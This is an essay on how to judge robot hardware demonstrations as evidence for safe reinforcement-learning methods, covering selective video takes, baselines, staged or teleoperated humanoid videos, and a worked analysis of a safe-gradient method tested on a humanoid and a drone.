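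A video of one good run is weak evidence that a method transfers from simulation to hardware if the laboratory could record many takes. In an invented example, a robot finishes its task within the limits in half of its runs if the method transfers and in a fifth if it doesn't. With four takes, the chance of at least one good run is 94 per cent if the method transfers and 59 per cent if it doesn't. With ten takes, the chances are 99.9 and 89 per cent, so a video of a good run raises a reviewer's belief that the method transfers only from 80 to 82 per cent. If the laboratory instead commits in advance to 20 runs and a pass mark of seven good ones, the robot has a 94 per cent chance of passing if the method transfers and a 9 per cent chance if it doesn't.

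The laboratory can learn a lot from a failed filming session. If no good take appears, the odds fall to $4 \times 0.05/0.40 = 0.5$, a belief of 33 per cent, close to the 31 per cent that follows from failing the fixed test. But outsiders learn of the failure only if the laboratory reports it. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics*, Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, complains that robot videos come without data on how many takes they needed or how general the solution is.

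Viewers also tend to infer much more than the task they saw. Brooks (2017) describes this as confusing performance with competence. When a person does one thing well, we can usually guess what else that person can do, but the same reasoning fails for robots. A humanoid shape probably makes the mistake easier. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the robot maker Agility Robotics, makes this point in Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026), comparing a dancing robot arm with a humanoid doing the same dance. The mistake could be serious for safety, because a humanoid that walks past someone without touching them looks careful but may not have detected the person at all.

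### Questions for a reviewer or funder

| Question | What a missing answer may hide |
|---|---|
| Did a baseline run on the same robot? | A much simpler controller might have done as well |
| Did anyone measure constraint violations? | The robot may have broken a limit without any visible sign |
| How many runs did the laboratory make, and how many does it show? | The film may be the best of many takes |
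| What did engineers tune on the robot? | The result may depend on weeks of adjustment to one machine |
| Was another safety layer or a human operator active? | Something other than the method may have kept the robot safe |
| Can another group repeat the result? | Success may depend on one room, one robot or one person's skill |

#### Baselines and measurements

The baseline can be very simple. Raffin, in *Designing and Running Real-World Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, presents a walking controller that takes 35 lines of code. Each joint follows a sine wave,

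$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin\big(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i\big) + b_i ,$$

and the phase $\theta_i$ advances at one speed while the leg swings and at another while the foot is on the ground. The controller uses no sensors. If it can also keep a four-legged robot's tilt within a limit on a flat floor, then a film of a learned policy doing so is no evidence that learning helped.

Video records a robot's motion, but many safety limits concern other quantities, such as force. *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient* (Brooks, 2025) argues that robotics is about deciding which forces to apply and managing the robot's kinetic energy, though newcomers think it is about specifying motions. A video shows a fall but not how hard a gripper presses on a hand. A viewer would probably also have missed the H1 humanoid's joint-speed violations.

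#### Runs and success criteria

Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recommend writing down detailed success criteria before the first run. They describe three members of their team watching a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then put down the cup, which tipped over. Two judged the run a failure and the third judged it a success. They also recommend alternating between policies within one session, without telling the evaluator which policy is running.

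If a demonstration is meant to support a safety claim, its evaluation criteria have to include the safety constraint. In one example from Kress-Gazit and colleagues, a robot put an energy bar on a tray, and collisions did not count as failures. In another, two arms flipped a pancake and served it on a plate, and the evaluator recorded collisions separately.

| Policy | Runs that completed the task | Runs with a collision |
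|---|---|---|
| A | 15 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| B | 11 of 17 | 2 of 17 |
| C | 4 of 23 | 0 of 23 |

Policy C was by far the worst at serving pancakes, yet it never hit anything. There are too few runs to rank the policies by collision rate, but reporting task success alone would have left out the only two collisions.

Percentages without run counts can mislead. Policy A succeeded in 83 per cent of runs and policy B in 65 per cent, but Kress-Gazit and colleagues calculate an 11 per cent probability that B is the better policy. With ten times as many runs and the same percentages, there would be almost no doubt that A is better.

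#### Tuning, hidden help and repetition

Even when a policy transfers zero-shot, engineers may have spent weeks measuring delays, adjusting motor gains and choosing a penalty weight by trial on the hardware. A user with a different robot will have to repeat that work, so the paper should include how long it took.

An extra safety layer is normal and often necessary, but, as in a competition, the laboratory should log every command that the layer changes.

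A laboratory may have trouble repeating even its own results. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs. After someone reorganised the laboratory, the policy failed in all eight runs from the same starting conditions. If its success rate had still been 65 per cent, the chance of eight failures in a row would have been about 0.02 per cent. They noticed the change because they had matched the shirt's starting positions. With only a video of a successful run from before the reorganisation, they would have had no baseline for comparison.

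#### What conferences ask

Conference rules partly address how to judge a hardware demonstration. For 2025, Robotics: Science and Systems' *Author Information* separated scientific papers from demonstration papers, whose titles had to begin with the word "Demonstrating". A demonstration paper could show its value by answering some of eight questions, including how the system works and how it compares with existing ones. None of the questions covers the number of runs or the failures, which is reasonable for a category intended for new tools, datasets and large deployments. A system that had been properly evaluated against alternatives belonged in the scientific category, unless the paper could not easily be made anonymous.

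The 2026 Conference on Robot Learning's *instruction for reviewers* describes evaluation on real robots as the strongest evidence for a method aimed at them, followed by a credible sim-to-real demonstration. This ranking is right if the hardware experiment tests the paper's main claim, but a hurried reviewer might give the same credit to a paper whose hardware experiment tests something else. The instructions partly guard against this, since their criteria also include whether the experiments objectively establish the claims, and they accept simulation where it is the appropriate testbed.

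### Staged and teleoperated robots

One successful run can prove that a task is possible, provided the robot did it by itself. Several disputes in 2025 and 2026 were about whether robots had performed tasks without human help.

In December 2025, Tesla's Optimus humanoid fell at an event in Miami called "Autonomy Visualized". Electrek (2025) wrote that Tesla still appeared to rely on remote operators, and that people had controlled much of what the robots did at an earlier event without Tesla explicitly disclosing it. The same month, the Chinese company EngineAI released a film of its T800 humanoid kicking and spinning. Some viewers suspected the film used computer graphics, although it carried a notice denying this, and the company then published raw footage (Thao, 2025).

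Brett Adcock, chief executive of the robot maker Figure, said a video of marching humanoids from its competitor UBTECH was fake. According to VnExpress' *'It is fake'*, UBTECH's chief brand officer replied that critics should come to China and see for themselves. In 2026, the software company Qualia posted a video of a humanoid washing dishes. Futurism's *Google DeepMind Partner Admits Its Video of a Humanoid Robot Is Fake* reports that Qualia's founder then admitted the humanoid was not a real robot.

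Raw footage can show whether a robot moved as claimed, but not how many attempts came before or whether someone off camera was steering. If someone was, the footage is evidence about the motors and balance but not about the policy, because the operator may have kept the robot away from obstacles. Teleoperation is not always a flaw, though. In Liu, Hou and colleagues' test beside electrical switches, the claim was about the filter, and an operator trying to break the constraint made the test harder.

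Makers often don't say whether the robot in a demonstration video is acting autonomously. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) covered ten robot videos from six makers. Three videos, all from Figure, stated whether the robot was autonomous, one did so partially, five did not, and one was not checked. Token Runner, a little-known site, also warns that such a label records what the maker claims, not what the robot did. Remote control can be poorly disclosed in products too, according to a February 2026 report in *MIT Technology Review*, summarised in AI Productivity's *MIT Investigation*. The main example is Neo, a home robot from the company 1X.

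Longer recordings leave less room for picking the best take. In May 2026, humanoids sorted packages on a livestream that lasted several days, which IEEE RAS's *Robots in Society, Business and Culture* (2026) called the month's most compelling humanoid footage. Viewers of such a stream could count dropped packages per hour, but they would still have to trust the maker's claim that no operator was involved.

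### A safe-gradient method on a humanoid and a drone

The November 2026 paper by Mestres and colleagues is a good case for applying the questions above, because it contains a theorem, simulated comparisons and two hardware demonstrations, each of which supports a different claim.

#### The update

The method is called robust safe gradient flow. Let $\theta$ be the weights of the policy's neural network, and let $V(\theta)$ be the policy's expected cost minus the allowed amount, so the policy is safe when $V \le 0$. In each training round, PPO proposes a change to the weights. The method replaces it with the closest change $\xi$ that satisfies

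$$\alpha V(\theta) + \nabla V(\theta)^{\top}\xi + \frac{\beta}{2}\lVert\xi\rVert^2 \le 0 ,$$

where $\nabla V$ is the gradient of the cost and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. The new weights are $\theta + h\xi$, with step size $h$.

This resembles a control barrier function filter, but it corrects changes to the policy during training instead of commands to the motors.

To see why the condition keeps the policy safe, let $L$ limit how fast the gradient can change. The cost after the update is then at most

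$$V + h\,\nabla V^{\top}\xi + \frac{L h^2}{2}\lVert\xi\rVert^2 \;\le\; (1-\alpha h)V - \frac{h}{2}(\beta - Lh)\lVert\xi\rVert^2 .$$

If $h$ is smaller than both $\beta/L$ and $1/\alpha$, the last term cannot raise the cost. A safe policy therefore stays safe, and an unsafe policy's excess cost falls by at least a fraction $\alpha h$ each round.

Suppose a policy's only adjustable parameter is the cart's top speed $\theta$, in m/s, and $V = \theta - 1$. Let $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and $h = 0.5, and suppose PPO always gives $\xi = 2$. Starting from 0.5 m/s, plain PPO would set the speed to 1.5 m/s in the first round. The corrected updates give 0.71, 0.84 and then 0.91 m/s, approaching the 1 m/s limit without crossing it.

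#### The guarantee and the published settings

For a real policy, $V$ and its gradient are unknown, so the algorithm estimates them from simulated episodes. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy after $t$ rounds satisfies

$$V(\theta_t) \le \Pi_t\, V(\theta_0) + (1-\Pi_t)\,\bar c , \qquad \Pi_t = (1-\alpha h)^t ,$$

where $\bar c$ is an allowance for estimation errors. A policy that starts safe never exceeds its budget by more than $\bar c$, and one that starts unsafe approaches that level.

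The speed of this approach depends on the settings. For humanoid walking, $\alpha$ was 0.00002, $h$ was 0.5 and training took about 7,900 rounds, so $\Pi_t$ was about 0.92 at the end. The untrained policy was presumably unsafe, since it could not yet stand, and under the theorem up to 92 per cent of its initial excess could remain after training. With the drone's settings, the bound on the excess halves every 46 rounds.

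The theorem also requires accurate estimates. Suppose the walking policy's discounted cost, which can be as high as 99, must be estimated to within 0.01, with a 5 per cent chance of any larger error over the whole run. The paper's formula then requires about 2.6 billion episodes per round. The experiment used 2,048 simulated robots, each for 32 steps. Even with 2.6 billion episodes, the small $\alpha$ would make $\bar c$ at least 2.5, which corresponds to two or three violating steps early in each episode.

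Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not meet the theorem's conditions on the number of episodes and the step size, and that they have no tight figures for the bias of PPO-style estimates. Their analysis also does not directly cover the crawling task, because they tightened its height limit from 30 to 20 cm during training. The theorem explains the idea behind the method, but the evidence that the method works comes from the experiments.

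#### The simulated comparisons

The simulated training curves cover squatting, crawling and walking on the Unitree G1 humanoid and obstacle avoidance on the Crazyflie drone, with five seeds per method. On all four tasks, the new method had far fewer episodes with a violation than plain PPO. On squatting, where the robot's base had to stay at least 40 cm above the floor, the new method was safer than CPO and performed the task better. It was also safer than the Lagrangian version of PPO and performed about as well.

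PPO with a simple penalty for unsafe behaviour did about as well when the penalty had the right weight. The new method's practical advantage is therefore that nobody has to search for that weight. This would be useful, and simulation is the right place to test it. But the new method has its own settings, and one of them, $\alpha$, was 5,000 times larger for the drone than for the humanoid. Mestres and colleagues report that the drone needed little tuning. Counting the tuning runs each method needed on each task would make the comparison fairer.

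#### The hardware demonstrations

| Question | The G1 and Crazyflie demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Baseline on the robot | No measured comparison. A caption contrasts squatting and crawling with plain PPO but does not specify whether PPO ran on the robot |
| Violations measured | No rate reported |
| Runs made and shown | No count reported |
| Tuning on the robot | None described |
| Other safety layers | Ordinary low-level controllers follow the policy's commands, and the paper describes no separate safety filter |
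| Repeatability | Fairly good: both robots are commercial products, and the paper lists the rewards and most training settings |

If the drone had flown into an obstacle, Mestres and colleagues would have had to give up the claim that this policy transfers without further training. They could still have kept the theorem, which concerns training, and the comparison with CPO, which comes from simulation. The demonstrations are therefore evidence only that such transfer is possible. That is still progress for a method that researchers had previously tested only in fairly simple simulations, and the paper's title refers only to "deployment" on the two robots.

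Other hardware studies test their claims more severely. Muraccioli and colleagues measured violations per second on the H1 with and without a filter, and found a joint-speed problem that had not appeared in their simulation. The comparison by As, Qu and colleagues used only five to ten runs per method on each robot, but the difference between SPiDR and plain domain randomisation was large enough to show.

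A similar measurement on the G1, using 20 pairs of squats with one squat per policy in each pair, would take about 47 minutes, allowing ten seconds per squat and a minute to reset the robot each time. Plain PPO is a safe baseline here because squatting a little below 40 cm is unlikely to damage the robot.

### Arguments for demonstrations

One successful run is enough to show that a task can be done, even if it was the best of a hundred attempts. But this is informative only if people doubted that the task was possible. Humanoids trained in simulation already walk in many laboratories, so another one adds little unless the constraint or the conditions are new.

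Running a robot also requires every part of the system to work at the same time. In the drone competition, for example, it became clear that Ekuflie's controller was too slow only when it had to fly a real drone. But a successful run doesn't show how much each part contributed. The roboticist Stefanie Tellex, in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Unit 8 Panel*, describes how hard it is to extract general principles from papers that amount to "I built this" and a video. Switching off one part and repeating the runs on the same robot would show what that part contributes, and would take little extra work once the robot is running.

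Demonstrations also reveal failures that nobody predicted, such as the uneven airflow over the air-hockey table. This may be the best reason to use hardware early, even before there is anything to measure. But other researchers benefit only if the laboratory publishes the failures, which a video of the successful take leaves out. Kress-Gazit and colleagues show how much a short description of failures can add. Two policies put the energy bar on the tray in 13 and 14 of 20 runs, nearly a tie. The first mostly failed by not grasping the bar or by dropping it, while the second always picked it up but sometimes took it to the wrong place. An engineer planning to use either policy near people would want to know which kind of failure to expect.

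Finally, demonstrations attract students, funding and public attention, and a field without these does less research. But a film of a robot succeeding is equally persuasive whether the method is good or the team kept trying until it worked. Brooks writes that graduate students will do everything they can to nurse a robot through a demonstration, whereas a customer's robot has to work without them. He estimates that a technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9 per cent of the time. This is a rule of thumb from one long career, but it is a reasonable warning against funding a product on the basis of a film.

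### Arguments against demonstrations

The complaint that roboticists demonstrate instead of experimenting is decades old. Brooks noted in *New Approaches to Robotics* that demonstration systems showed a model in operation, with no control experiment and very little quantitative data.

Selective reporting is the easiest part of this problem to fix. A laboratory can announce a date in advance and publish every run after it, including the bad ones. Filming them all takes almost no extra effort.

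A method's merit is harder to separate from the work that went into it. A team that spends six months getting its own method to run on a robot and an afternoon on the baseline will probably get better results with its own method. Spending equal time on both would be fairer, but few laboratories can spare another six months. They can at least report the hours spent on each. Those hours also help readers choose a method, because one that needs six months of expert attention on every new robot may be a worse choice than a slightly less safe one that works in a week.

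Researchers use simulated and physical experience to answer different questions, so price per hour is the wrong basis for comparing them. Cost is nevertheless the most general objection to hardware demonstrations. They take money and months that could go to other work, and simulated experience costs far less. For the new method alone, Mestres and colleagues' four tasks with five seeds each add up to more than seven years of simulated movement, which no laboratory could collect on one humanoid.

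### Comparing a robot with more simulation

It is better to judge each experiment by the decision it could change. Suppose a company is considering a product that relies on a safety method. The company would gain \$100,000 if the method transfers to the robot and lose the same amount if it doesn't. If it believes the chance of transfer is 80 per cent, it would go ahead and expect to gain \$60,000.

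The fixed-protocol test lets the company cancel if the robot fails. There is a 72 per cent chance that the method transfers and passes, and a 2 per cent chance that it doesn't transfer but passes anyway. The expected gain rises to

$$0.72 \times 100{,}000 - 0.02 \times 100{,}000 = 70{,}000$$

dollars, so the test is worth up to \$10,000. Another laboratory's video is worth nothing to the company in this example. It raises the belief from 80 to 86 per cent, and the company would have gone ahead at either figure.

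1X announced its Neo robot at \$20,000. Three months of engineering at, say, \$10,000 a month would bring the cost of the test to \$50,000, five times what it is worth. If the product could instead gain or lose \$1 million, the test would be worth \$100,000, and buying the robot would make sense.

Simulation can come first in either case. Suppose a sim-to-sim test passes 90 per cent of methods that transfer and 50 per cent of those that don't. By the same calculation, the test is worth only \$2,000 at the smaller stake, but the computing time may cost far less than that. If the method failed the test, the company's belief that it transfers would fall to 44 per cent, and the company could drop the plan before buying anything.

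A research laboratory's decisions are harder to value in money, but the same reasoning applies. When a laboratory is choosing which of three algorithms to develop further, more seeds and simulated tasks could change its choice. Trials on a robot probably couldn't, because few laboratories can run enough of them to separate similar algorithms. When it is deciding whether people may stand near the robot, more simulated runs will not help unless someone has measured how the simulator's errors affect the relevant safety limit.

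Once the robot is working in the laboratory, the purchase and the months of engineering are also behind the group, and a comparison requires only the extra runs. A group that owns a G1 and has already trained both squatting policies needs 47 more minutes for a measured comparison. If plain PPO kept the height limit just as well on the robot, the group would have a good reason to reconsider which algorithm to use for its next humanoid.
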